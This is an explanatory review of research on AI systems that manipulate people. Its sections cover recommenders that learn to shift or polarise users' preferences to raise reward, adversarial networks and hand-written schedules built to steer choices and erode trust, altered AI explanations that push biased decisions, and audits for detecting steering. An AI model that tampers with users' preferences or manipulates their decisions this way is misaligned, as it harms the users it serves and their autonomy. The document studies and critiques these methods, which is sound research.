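A myopic system compares 60% with 40% and always shows A. A long-horizon system that maximises clicks over 20 rounds always shows B. It gets fewer clicks at first, but the totals are level after round 9 and B is ahead from then on. However, the 20 showings of B are worth only 8 clicks under the user's initial preferences, compared with 12 for A. They are worth 18 under the preferences the user ends up with.

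The discount factor can reverse the decision. With γ at 0.9, the discounted total over 20 rounds is 5.8 for B and 5.3 for A, so the system still does better by changing the user. At 0.8, A has the higher total, 3.0 to 2.8. Engineers may choose this number to make training stable, without thinking about users' tastes.

The system also has to learn that B's rate rises, which requires data from people who have seen B many times. A myopic system that always shows A never collects that data. An incentive to change the user can therefore exist without affecting what the system does.

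### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner responds to such an incentive. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users like, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive is *present* if the shift would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the training method keeps the learner from responding to it, and *revealed* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it adopts the incentivised behaviour.

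In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. Steady cooperation is better in the long run, but a learner rewarded only for the current round should never cooperate. With ordinary training, such learners did not. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, many learners began to cooperate, although each one still learned only from its current reward. One reason is that the replacement step favours learners whose earlier cooperation has raised their current score.

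They also simulated a news site where showing an article always increases interest in its topic, and where users come back less if the top article doesn't interest them. Population-based training made the recommender predict clicks more accurately, but it also changed users' interests more. The simulation guaranteed that users' interests would change, so the experiment shows only that population-based training increased the change. This increase appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so tests on a less accurate one could miss it.

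One proposed remedy was *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it cannot benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site.

The result matters for platforms that train models on the next click but choose between them by retention. If a company keeps whichever version brings back the most users after a week, it is also selecting over a longer period than its models train on. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case, and comparing a few versions selects much less strongly than population-based training does. Still, training models only on immediate clicks does not guarantee that the whole development process ignores longer-term effects.

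### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a causal diagram to show how the incentive arises. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and one of its paths is

recommendation → user's later interests → later clicks → reward

The user's interests need their own place in the diagram because the system's records do not capture them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article about national politics.

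*User tampering* is learnable if the system can raise its reward by changing those hidden interests. The system exploits tampering if its trained policy makes different recommendations than it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect users' interests. The diagram shows only that tampering is possible. Whether a system learns to tamper depends on how users respond and how training goes.

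To test whether a system would learn to change what users want, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that recommended 30 items to each of five users. Each item came from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user, for example, initially clicked 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. Each item from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely, on average, to click items from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender used *Q-learning*, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation.

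With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing items, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing items, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use a polarising strategy on the centrist, on whom the simulated effect did not work. The same pattern appeared with partisan users who were not included in training.

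A simple comparison policy recommended at random for the first ten rounds, then stuck with the source that had done best, and achieved a similar total. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training consistently led to tampering even though a safer policy was about as good. But it also means avoiding tampering would have lowered the total only slightly here, so even a small penalty might have been enough to prevent it.

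The polarising effect comes from an experiment by Bail and colleagues (2018), who paid Twitter users to follow an account that shared opposing political views. Republicans became more conservative, while the shift among Democrats was small enough to be due to chance. The simulation applies the effect equally to both sides. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) extended the idea to designers who deliberately reward a system for moving users' politics. Sparr also used simulated users, and did not try to prove that anyone is doing this now.

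### Forecasting preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a recommender would change its users before they deploy it. In their model, a user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, u_t, and each item is a list of the same length, x. The user's engagement with an item is u_t · x, which is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For example, a user with preferences of 0.8 for sport and 0.6 for politics has an engagement of 0.8 with a pure sport item, (1, 0). The preferences are part of a hidden state that changes after each set of items the user sees.

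Because nobody can observe this state, a neural network learns to estimate how likely each set of preferences is at each point in a person's history of what they saw and chose. A version of the logit formula turns those preferences into predicted choices from the next list, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the real choices. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it produce a list, draw a simulated choice from the network, add both to the history and repeat. Many such runs forecast how preferences would change.

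The next step is to judge the forecast. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define every bad change, and instead name a few *safe shifts* that they trust not to be especially harmful. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the *natural preference shift*, which they approximate by the way preferences would move under a recommender that picks items at random. The distance between a policy's effect and a safe shift is

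D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

where x_t is the item the user chooses under the policy, u_t is the user's preferences under that policy, u_t^safe is what they would have been under the safe shift, and E means the average over possible outcomes. The distance is large when people engage with items that they would not have cared for otherwise. In the example with two topics, using click rates as engagement and initial preferences as the safe shift, always showing B has a distance of 15.25 − 8 = 7.25. Always showing A has a distance of zero.

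Subtracting these distances from engagement gives an objective that a recommender can train on. With suitable weights, this amounts to adding up engagement under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences. In the example, using only the first two, B scores 15.25 + 8 = 23.25 and A scores 12 + 12 = 24, so the penalised system shows A even over 20 rounds.

The test used simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. These preferences started near 130 degrees and gradually shifted to suit what the users expected to see. Users chose more predictably when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, especially 270. Under random recommendations, preferences drifted mostly toward 80 degrees, while the long-horizon recommender drove them to 270. The myopic recommender also pushed them toward 270, but less strongly.

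| Recommender | Engagement under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the combined measure, the long-horizon policy did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon policy. The penalised policy's lead is less impressive than it looks, because it was trained to maximise that measure. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would consider it so.

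These figures assume full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the recommenders trained on the learned model instead, the penalised one still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. The learned model estimated the lower sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value, but still ranked the two policies correctly.

### Three objections

The first objection is that in all these simulations, researchers assumed how users would behave. Carroll and colleagues say they set theirs up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences. Choosing something can make people like it more, as in the experiments that followed Brehm's, but nobody has shown that interest rises by a steady 5 points per showing. People also get bored, and if repetition lowered B's click rate, the long-horizon system would have no incentive to promote it.

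Learning the user model from real data would only partly solve this. Different preferences can predict the same choices, and an error in the choice formula can be mistaken for a fact about the user. A formula that omits position bias, for instance, would count clicks on the top item as evidence that the user likes it. Carroll and colleagues found that their method still worked with a moderately wrong formula, but did worse as the error grew. The simulations support the claim that a system may learn to shift preferences if users respond in an exploitable way, but only field experiments can show how strongly real users respond.

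A second objection is that the argument blames long horizons too much. The myopic system in the circle simulation also moved preferences, without being rewarded for doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) finds that the length of the horizon affects influence in several ways. A longer horizon lets a system learn forms of influence that take many steps, and gives the influence more time to increase reward. The paper proves that, in a simple class of models, a system with a long enough horizon will always have an incentive to change a user's preferences if the new ones yield a higher average reward. In the two-topic example, the horizon becomes long enough at ten rounds.

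But a system with a longer horizon can also learn from the later harms of influencing users. Clickbait gets the next click but lowers the user's trust in the site, so a myopic system keeps showing it, while a long-horizon one can learn to stop. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some harmful incentives but leaves or creates others.

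The third objection concerns natural shifts. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use random recommendations as a rough stand-in for their ideal, a user who could see and weigh all the content there is. But what a random recommender shows depends on what the platform stocks, so on a site full of angry political videos, a drift toward anger would count as natural.

The two-topic example has the same problem. A random recommender would show B about half the time, and B's click rate would rise anyway. Under the resulting preferences, 20 showings of B are worth about 12.7 clicks, more than A's 12. A measure meant to detect the shift toward B would therefore score B higher. A natural baseline can also penalise good changes, such as those a music teacher causes.

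### Why engagement misreports wants

Engagement could be a poor guide to users' preferences even if those preferences never changed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a host whose guest has just finished a bowl of crisps. The host may kindly refill the bowl while the guest wishes someone would take it away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad instead, refilling it would probably have been right.

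Their model divides the user into an impulsive part, called system 1, and a reflective part, called system 2, whose preferences count as the person's real ones. Each item the reflective part wants is worth v on average, and each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective part still wants more. The impulsive part has a probability p of being drawn in by each item, and when that happens the user carries on automatically. The expected session length T and net benefit S are

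T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the time they stayed after wanting to leave. If S would be negative, they don't visit. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
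| More lasting interest (q = 13/14, p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still (q = 0.9, p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, but the user gains seven times as much in the second. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making content harder to stop using, sessions lengthen until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change nothing else, sessions are longest exactly where the user's net benefit has fallen to zero. Content that is harder to stop using can also be more enjoyable, and then engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

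The platform in this model wants its users to be happy but misreads their behaviour, so the result doesn't depend on greed. The result also limits what a platform can learn from retention. A returning user in the model expects some benefit from the visit, but that benefit could be 7 or barely above zero. Questionnaires give a platform evidence it can't get from session length, but a user who answers after a preference shift already has the new preferences.

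### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues took up that problem in a 2024 analysis. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a single, fixed reward function, but their model allows the reward function to change with the person's beliefs, emotions and preferences, and allows the system's actions to cause that change. The difficulty is that different versions of the same person may disagree about what the system should do.

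In the main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates an exposure at −100 before he believes in them and at +100 once he does. If the system adds up the ratings he gives at the time, its total returns to zero after two exposures and is positive from the third. Over three or more exposures, it therefore does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though by his original preferences it should never expose him to the theories at all.

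Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table also applies them to the two-topic example, assuming that without the system the user would keep seeing A and their tastes would stay the same.

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | Choice over 20 rounds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | B | Can reward changing the person |
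| Final reward | By the preferences they end up with | B | Ignores what they wanted before |
| Initial reward | By the preferences they started with | A | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences they would have had without the system | A | Gives up on improving those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | By preferences at each step, which the system must not alter | A | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
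| Myopic reward | By current preferences, for the next step only | A | Still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone must decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person must find the result at least as good as no system | A | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |

Recommenders that maximise total engagement come closest to the first objective. The second resembles training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. Serving people's initial preferences can also cause harm, even though it seems cautious. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there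 even after he came to hate it.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most careful about influence. It allows a change only if the result would be acceptable to the person as they were before it, as they are after it, and as every other version of them that the system could bring about. That rules out converting Bob, but also many changes that people are later glad of. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective is right for every case, though they point out that people manage to help one another without one.

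Click rates alone cannot show whether a change in the user's preferences is desirable. Most people would welcome the rise from 40% to 90% if topic B were lessons in a language the user has always wanted to speak, but most would object if it were conspiracy videos. The click rates are the same in both cases, so a system needs other information to treat them differently, such as which preferences the user would like to have.

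## Experiments with algorithms built to steer human choices, from 2019

The recommender simulations relied on assumptions about how users would respond. Since 2019, several teams have tested steering algorithms on real people, in tasks simple enough for the experimenter to control everything a person sees.

### A hundred choices and fifty rewards

Dan and Loewenstein designed the task that most of this work uses. A person makes 100 choices between two sides of a screen and tries to collect as many rewards as possible, each worth one US cent. Before each choice, a schedule assigns a reward to one side, to both or to neither. The person then learns whether the chosen side had a reward, but not whether the other side did. Over the session, the schedule must assign exactly 25 rewards to each side. The schedule's designer picks one side as the target and tries to make people choose it as often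 as possible.

Because both sides have the same number of rewards, only the timing of those rewards can favour the target. Someone who always picks the same side collects 25 rewards, whichever side it is, and someone who tosses a coin each time also collects 25 on average. To do better, people have to anticipate where the next reward will be.

A fixed schedule sets all the rewards in advance, and there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to do this. In a responsive schedule, each reward can depend on the person's earlier choices. It doesn't have to, so a responsive schedule can match any fixed one, and the best responsive schedule is at least as good as the best fixed schedule.

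### An adversary trained against a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a responsive schedule without writing any rule for it. They first fitted a *recurrent neural network* to records of 484 people who had done the task under ordinary schedules. Such a network carries a summary of past events from one step to the next. This one took in each choice and its result, updated a summary made of ten numbers, and estimated the probability that the person would choose each side next.

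The researchers then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one, the *adversary*, against it. Before each simulated choice, the adversary received the first network's memory and predictions, the number of choices made and the number of rewards already assigned to each side. It could then reward the target, the other side, both or neither. It scored a point whenever the simulated person chose the target. Training maximised its total over all 100 choices, so it was a long-horizon system in the terms used for recommenders.

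In the test, 157 new people did the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The first network tracked each person's choices and passed its updated memory to the adversary. On average, people chose the target 70% of the time. The simulated people had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so some of what the adversary had learned about the network didn't carry over to humans.

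Its main tactic was to place rewards on the other side when the person was unlikely to choose it. Suppose the schedule assigns each side's 25 rewards when the person has a 90% chance of choosing the target. On average, the person will collect 22.5 of the target's rewards but only 2.5 of the other side's. If they choose the target 70 times in all, they will have been rewarded on 32% of those choices but on only 8% of their choices of the other side, although the schedule assigned both sides the same number of rewards. It is then sensible for the person to prefer the target, even though the evidence they have seen is misleading.

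Simulated sessions show how the adversary created such moments. In one, it rewarded the target repeatedly at the start, then used up the other side's rewards once the simulated person had settled on the target. It also began to reward the target less often, which saved rewards for later without much changing the choices. When the simulated person chose the other side, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated person tended to try the other side once and go back to the target if that choice wasn't rewarded. The adversary left that first try unrewarded and put a reward on the other side for the next choice.

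How well these tactics worked depended on the kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a simple Q-learning algorithm. It drew 73.4% of that algorithm's choices to the target, but only 58.1% when tested on the network fitted to people. The adversary trained on the human data drew only 55.2% of the Q-learning algorithm's choices to the target.

The adversary responded to people's choices as it steered them, but all its training took place against the network. Dezfouli and colleagues considered training on people impractical because people are slow and the method needs a great many examples. A large website could gather examples more easily, but it would have to expose real customers to the adversary's early mistakes. Training against the network also has a drawback, because the network learned from ordinary sessions and may predict choices badly in the unusual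 situations an adversary creates.

### Mistakes and trust

The same method worked on a test of self-control called a go/no-go task. People press the space bar when they see a "go" shape and hold back when they see a "no-go" shape, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. This adversary's objective was to cause as many mistakes as possible. It could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the person's responses.

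The 139 participants who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. These averages leave out people who made 32 or more errors. The adversary spread the no-go trials through the session but put more of them near the end, when people in the training data had been more likely to press by mistake. Putting them all at the end would probably have failed, because people could then have concentrated for a short stretch. The adversary caused this small increase in errors without adding no-go trials or adapting to individual participants.

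In a third experiment, participants played ten rounds of an investment game against the adversary. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could invest any amount. The experimenter tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. Each unit was worth a cent to the participant.

One version of the adversary, which 209 people faced, maximised its own earnings. It returned a lot in the early rounds, which encouraged people to invest more, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that made random repayments.

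Another version, tested on 155 people, aimed to make the two sides' total earnings equal. Someone who invests 10 units keeps 10, and the adversary receives 30. If it returns a third of that, both finish the round with 20. But if the person invests fewer than 5, they finish ahead even when the adversary returns nothing, so equal earnings are impossible in that round. This version therefore also made generous early repayments to raise later investments. It left a smaller earnings gap than random repayments or the selfish version did.

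The designers changed only the reward between the two versions, and both built trust early on. A person who saw the first few repayments could not easily have told which version they faced.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein had published their task as an invitation to the Choice Engineering Competition, in which teams submitted schedules to a fixed track, a responsive track or both. The organisers wanted to know whether designs based on mathematical models of choice, which they called *choice engineering*, would beat designs based on psychological principles and intuition. They tested the entries on 3,521 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom faced one schedule, and assigned more people to the schedules that were doing best.

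The competition produced two articles in 2025 with apparently opposite conclusions. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, concluded that choice engineering was the most successful approach. The winning model, CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), combines several tendencies in how people learn from rewards. According to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, a reposted university press release, the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition alone.

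Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that a rule written by hand, named RaCaS for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", beat every other entry. Two nearly identical versions drew 70.4% and 69.2% of choices to the target. The combined figure was 69.8% across the 262 people who faced either one.

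RaCaS rewards the target in a pattern that people can follow:

| Choices | When the target pays |
|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | Every second click on it |
| 12 to 25 | Every third |
| 26 to 40 | Every fourth |
| 41 to 60 | Every fifth |
| 61 to 80 | Every fourth |
| 81 to 100 | Every third |

If the person tries the other side, the pattern stops and resumes only when they commit to the target again. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, rewards become easier to get. RaCaS puts rewards on the other side only when the target is also due for one, or at the end of the session. Someone who has worked out the pattern is most likely to click the target when its reward is due, and so to miss the one on the other side. The adversary trained by Dezfouli and colleagues had learned to hide rewards in much the same way, without a human theory of why it worked.

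*Behind RaCaS*, an account by the winning team, traces the idea to colleagues' reactions to the team's fixed schedules. Colleagues who tried the schedules kept remarking that they had figured out the logic. This suggested that people might enjoy being able to predict rewards, and might stay with a predictable option for that reason.

The two articles are compatible because they compare different things. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe an earlier preprint by the organisers as covering the fixed track, where CATIE produced the best schedule. RaCaS, a hand-written rule that responded to choices, beat the best fixed schedule by about 5 percentage points, which puts that schedule at roughly 65%. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, responding to choices added 6 points even when the same model of the learner guided both schedules. RaCaS may therefore have won because it was responsive, so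 its win does not show that intuition beats a good model.

The case for models over intuition is also weaker than the press release suggests. The RaCaS team entered fixed schedules based on simple principles, such as putting the target's rewards early and the other side's late. Their best schedule drew roughly 64% of choices to the target, not significantly different from the winner's share. A good model may outperform the typical intuitive design, but on this evidence it has little advantage over the best one.

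### What steering cost people

People who faced RaCaS won about 25.4 rewards on average, close to the 25 they could expect from tossing a coin. Those who faced the other schedules won about 29 or 30, so RaCaS participants each earned roughly 4 cents less. This was partly because RaCaS often put rewards on both sides at once, when a person could collect only one. Participants also missed many of the rewards it left on the other side for the final choices.

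Within the RaCaS group, people who chose the two sides about equally won 28 rewards, and everyone else averaged 24.6. This comparison is less conclusive, because people who kept exploring both sides may have been better at the task anyway. Still, RaCaS is a case of exploitation, because it steered people in a way that reduced their rewards.

It is less clear that the pattern itself attracted people. About three quarters of the rewards that RaCaS participants found came from the target side, which also gave more reward per click, so they could have learned to prefer it from the rewards alone. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the appeal of predictability from a feeling of control or from ordinary reinforcement. They suggest comparing algorithms that differ in how regular their rewards are. This test would be most informative if the algorithms hid the non-target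 side's rewards equally well.

### A learned schedule and a hand-written one

The learned adversary drew 70% of choices and the hand-written rule 69.8%. Both teams used Mechanical Turk and paid 40 cents plus a cent for each reward. But they recruited different people at different times, and nobody has compared the two schedules in one experiment, so the close match could easily be a coincidence. If individuals varied as much in the first sample as in the second, the results would be compatible with a true difference of about 3 percentage points in either direction.

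The figures provide no evidence that machine learning steers people more strongly than a clever rule. Its advantage is needing less insight into people. Dezfouli and colleagues used one general method for three quite different tasks, changing only the data and the reward, whereas RaCaS would not work in the investment game without a new idea.

A well-chosen fixed list of rewards, the same for everyone, was enough to produce most of the bias, moving the figure from 50% to about 65%. Adjusting the rewards in response to each person added about 5 points more.

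### Computing a helpful nudge

Algorithms can also search for ways of presenting options that help people choose. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) models thinking as a series of decisions about whether to look up another fact. Each lookup takes effort, and people continue only while they expect the improvement in their decision to be worth it. A nudge can make some facts easier to find, and an algorithm can calculate which ones.

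In their experiment, people chose among six gambles. Each paid one of three amounts, depending on the colour of a ball drawn at random. The expected value of a gamble *a* is

EU(a) = Σ p(o) U(a, o)

where p(o) is the probability of colour o, U(a, o) is what the gamble pays for that colour, and the sum runs over the three colours. People could see the probabilities, but many of the payoffs were hidden. Revealing one took up to four clicks, at a cost of one point each.

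The algorithm could reduce the cost of revealing payoffs by a total of 6 points, when revealing them all would have cost 36 on average. It had access to all the hidden payoffs and used a model of how people search to predict what each reduction would lead them to find and choose. For comparison, the same participants solved problems in which the computer reduced three randomly chosen costs by 2 points each.

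| Average per problem | Random reductions | Computed reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Points spent on clicks | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Payoff of the chosen gamble | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Net points | 81.55 | 89.66 |

The computed nudges led people to better gambles with less searching. Callaway and colleagues recruited 150 people for this test, and ten points were worth one cent, so the gain was less than a cent per problem. Random reductions are also a weak baseline. *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023), a longer article on the same approach, reports that computed nudges improved decisions more than intuitive ones did. It also finds that the model accounts for known effects of defaults, suggested alternatives and highlighting.

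The method requires someone to specify the nudge's objective. In this experiment, it was the payoff minus the cost of searching. But Callaway and colleagues also describe an objective of maximising the probability that people choose one particular option. The algorithm would then make it easy to find facts that favour that option or count against its rivals. A kettle shop could use it to mislead customers with genuine reviews, by putting the good reviews of its most profitable kettle on the first screen and the bad ones three clicks away.

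The method would be harder to apply outside the laboratory. In the gambling task, every step of a person's search is a visible click with a known cost, whereas a shop would have to guess what its visitors are thinking about. People may also draw conclusions from the nudge itself, for example that an easily found fact must be important.

### Altered explanations

Many AI systems that advise people on decisions also show reasons for their advice. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, score how much each piece of information pushed the system toward its answer. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether changing these scores would change people's decisions when the advice stayed the same.

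Each participant made 15 decisions in one of four tasks. The tasks were to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. Li and Yin first fitted a small neural network for each task to the decisions of 42 to 80 people. These models predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, where random guessing between yes and no would get about 50%.

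An algorithm then searched for the scores that would make a target decision most likely according to the fitted model. It started from random numbers, and its only constraint was that the scores add up in favour of the AI's actual advice. It needed no access to the AI. The resulting explanations therefore did not have to reflect the AI's real reasons. This goes beyond framing because it changes the content of the explanation.

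In the hostile version, the algorithm pushed people to judge that men but not women earned more than $50,000, and that Black but not white defendants would reoffend. Li and Yin compared these participants with others who saw ordinary explanations, with 59 to 92 people per group. They measured fairness by the difference in false positive and false negative rates between the two groups being judged. In the income and reoffending tasks, the altered explanations significantly widened the gap in false positives, such as wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend. In the biased-text task, they widened the gap in false negatives. The result for toxic texts was only marginally significant.

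A second version was designed to make people more accurate. Its target decisions came from a model that combined the AI's advice with judgements people had made on their own. Accuracy rose in every task except toxicity, one of the four, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. The helpful explanations were just as artificial as the hostile ones, so they could still mislead anyone who used them to learn how the AI works.

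People rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice the manipulation. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so the ratings don't show whether people could pick out the altered version if they saw both. Most users of a real system would also see only one kind.

### Detecting a steering schedule

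An auditor might be able to detect from records of people's behaviour that a schedule is steering them, even if they can't see it themselves. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting a recurrent network with a memory of only four numbers to each user's choices. The auditor then calculates the network's *fixed point*, the level at which its preference would settle if the same event kept happening, such as choosing one side and getting no reward.

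In George and colleagues' analysis of a two-option task, this fixed point moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to 1.11 under an adversary. If these numbers are log-odds of choosing that side, the settled probability rises from 44% to 75%. People steered by the adversary would then tend to keep choosing a side that no longer gave rewards. The proposed audit flags users whose fixed point has moved outside the normal range. The researchers also found changes in a go/no-go task.

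Flagging a user would still not prove that anyone was steering them. A person may keep returning to an option because it was good for a long time, and the fitted network may change because a new schedule produces different kinds of data. An auditor also needs to know how people behave without steering, which is hard to find out if every user has been using the same learning system for years. Access to the schedule would make the job much easier. In the 100-choice task, an auditor could use it to count the rewards on each side that people never collected, and see that one side's rewards were hidden.

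George and colleagues report that a person's fixed points before the manipulation predict how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60. They class 36% of people as resistant. Such a forecast could help a regulator decide whom to protect or a firm decide whom to target.

### How far the results carry

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compare their standardised effect of 1.16 with the corrected average of 0.04 for published nudges. The comparison exaggerates the difference. Their figure comes from the best entry in a competition and measures the distance from an even split over 100 choices between two interchangeable sides. The average for nudges covers real behaviour such as eating and saving, where people already have habits and preferences.

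Prior preferences would probably reduce the effect a lot. In the logit model, raising an indifferent person's chance of choosing the target from 50% to 70% is equivalent to adding 0.85 to the target's value. A person who prefers the other option by 2 chooses the target only 12% of the time. The same addition would raise this to 24%, so the person would still usually choose what they prefer. It is unknown whether timing adds the same amount when people have real preferences.

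Participants also had little reason to question a pattern that seemed to work, because seeing through RaCaS would gain them only a few cents. Online workers may be in a hurry to finish, and may not behave like someone choosing a mortgage. They also had to complete the session to be paid in full, while a shopper who keeps getting poor results can go to another shop. This competition limits what a firm can gain from steering, as long as customers notice the poor results.

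But the experiments also put the algorithms under limits that a business would not face. The 25-reward rule stopped them from rewarding the target option more often. Each algorithm controlled only one part of its task, such as the timing of rewards, the order of shapes or the size of repayments. The algorithms had at most a few hundred choices to work with and could not train on the people they were trying to steer. A shopping site can change prices, wording, order and which options it offers, and it may have years of each customer's history.

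These tasks measured people's choices only while the reward schedule was running, so they do not show whether anyone still preferred the target side after the rewards stopped.

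## Field tests of ranking systems on real users, from 2015

The two buttons in the 100-choice task meant nothing to participants, but voters and social media users bring opinions, friends and habits to what they see. Since 2015, researchers have tested how much the ranking of search results and posts changes what these users think and do. The first experiments used a mock search engine and reported very large effects. Most later ones, run on working platforms, found little or no change in attitudes, although ranking clearly affected what people saw and how long they stayed.

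### Search results and undecided voters

In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published an article on five experiments with 4,556 people. Epstein reprints it in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his testimony to the US Senate. Participants read short biographies of the candidates in an election and said how they would vote. They then researched the candidates for up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine and answered again. Everyone could reach the same 30 results, spread over five pages. The order favoured one candidate, favoured the other, or alternated between them.

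In four of the experiments, the participants were Americans and the election was Australia's in 2010, which few of them knew anything about. The largest had 2,100 online participants, 700 in each group.

| Order of results | Preferred Gillard before | Preferred Gillard after |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring Gillard | 317 | 489 |
| Favouring Abbott | 316 | 228 |
| Alternating | 333 | 377 |

Epstein and Robertson summarised this as a "vote manipulation power" of 37.1%. Before the search, 701 people preferred the candidate whom their results would favour (317 in the first group and 384 in the second). Afterwards 961 did, an increase of 37.1%. Three smaller experiments in San Diego, with 102 people each, gave 48.4%, 63.3% and 36.7%. The fifth experiment, held in India during the 2014 national election with 2,150 people who had not yet voted and knew the three main candidates well, gave 10.6%.

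In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that this measure adds together the effects of opposite manipulations, when a real search engine could carry out only one. In the American experiment, Gillard gained 25 percentage points when the results favoured her, and Abbott gained 13 when they favoured him. Since participants who saw alternating results also moved 6 points toward Gillard, each bias accounted for a shift of 18 or 19 points. In India, the favoured candidates gained between 2 and 4 points.

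The combined figure can be used to predict the margin that biased results create between two candidates. Suppose 8% of voters are undecided and use the internet, and they are evenly split between the candidates. If biased results raise one candidate's support among them by 25%, that candidate goes from 4% of all voters to 5%, and the rival drops to 3%. The resulting margin is 2 points, as the formula in the 2015 article predicts. But the bias has swayed only one in eight of these undecided voters, or 12.5%, whereas the article describes the 25% as the proportion swayed.

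Other widely repeated figures are weaker. The Indian result rises to 19.8% only after excluding 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. The claim that bias can shift 80% of some groups is based on results for moderate Republicans, one of many overlapping subgroups in the American data.

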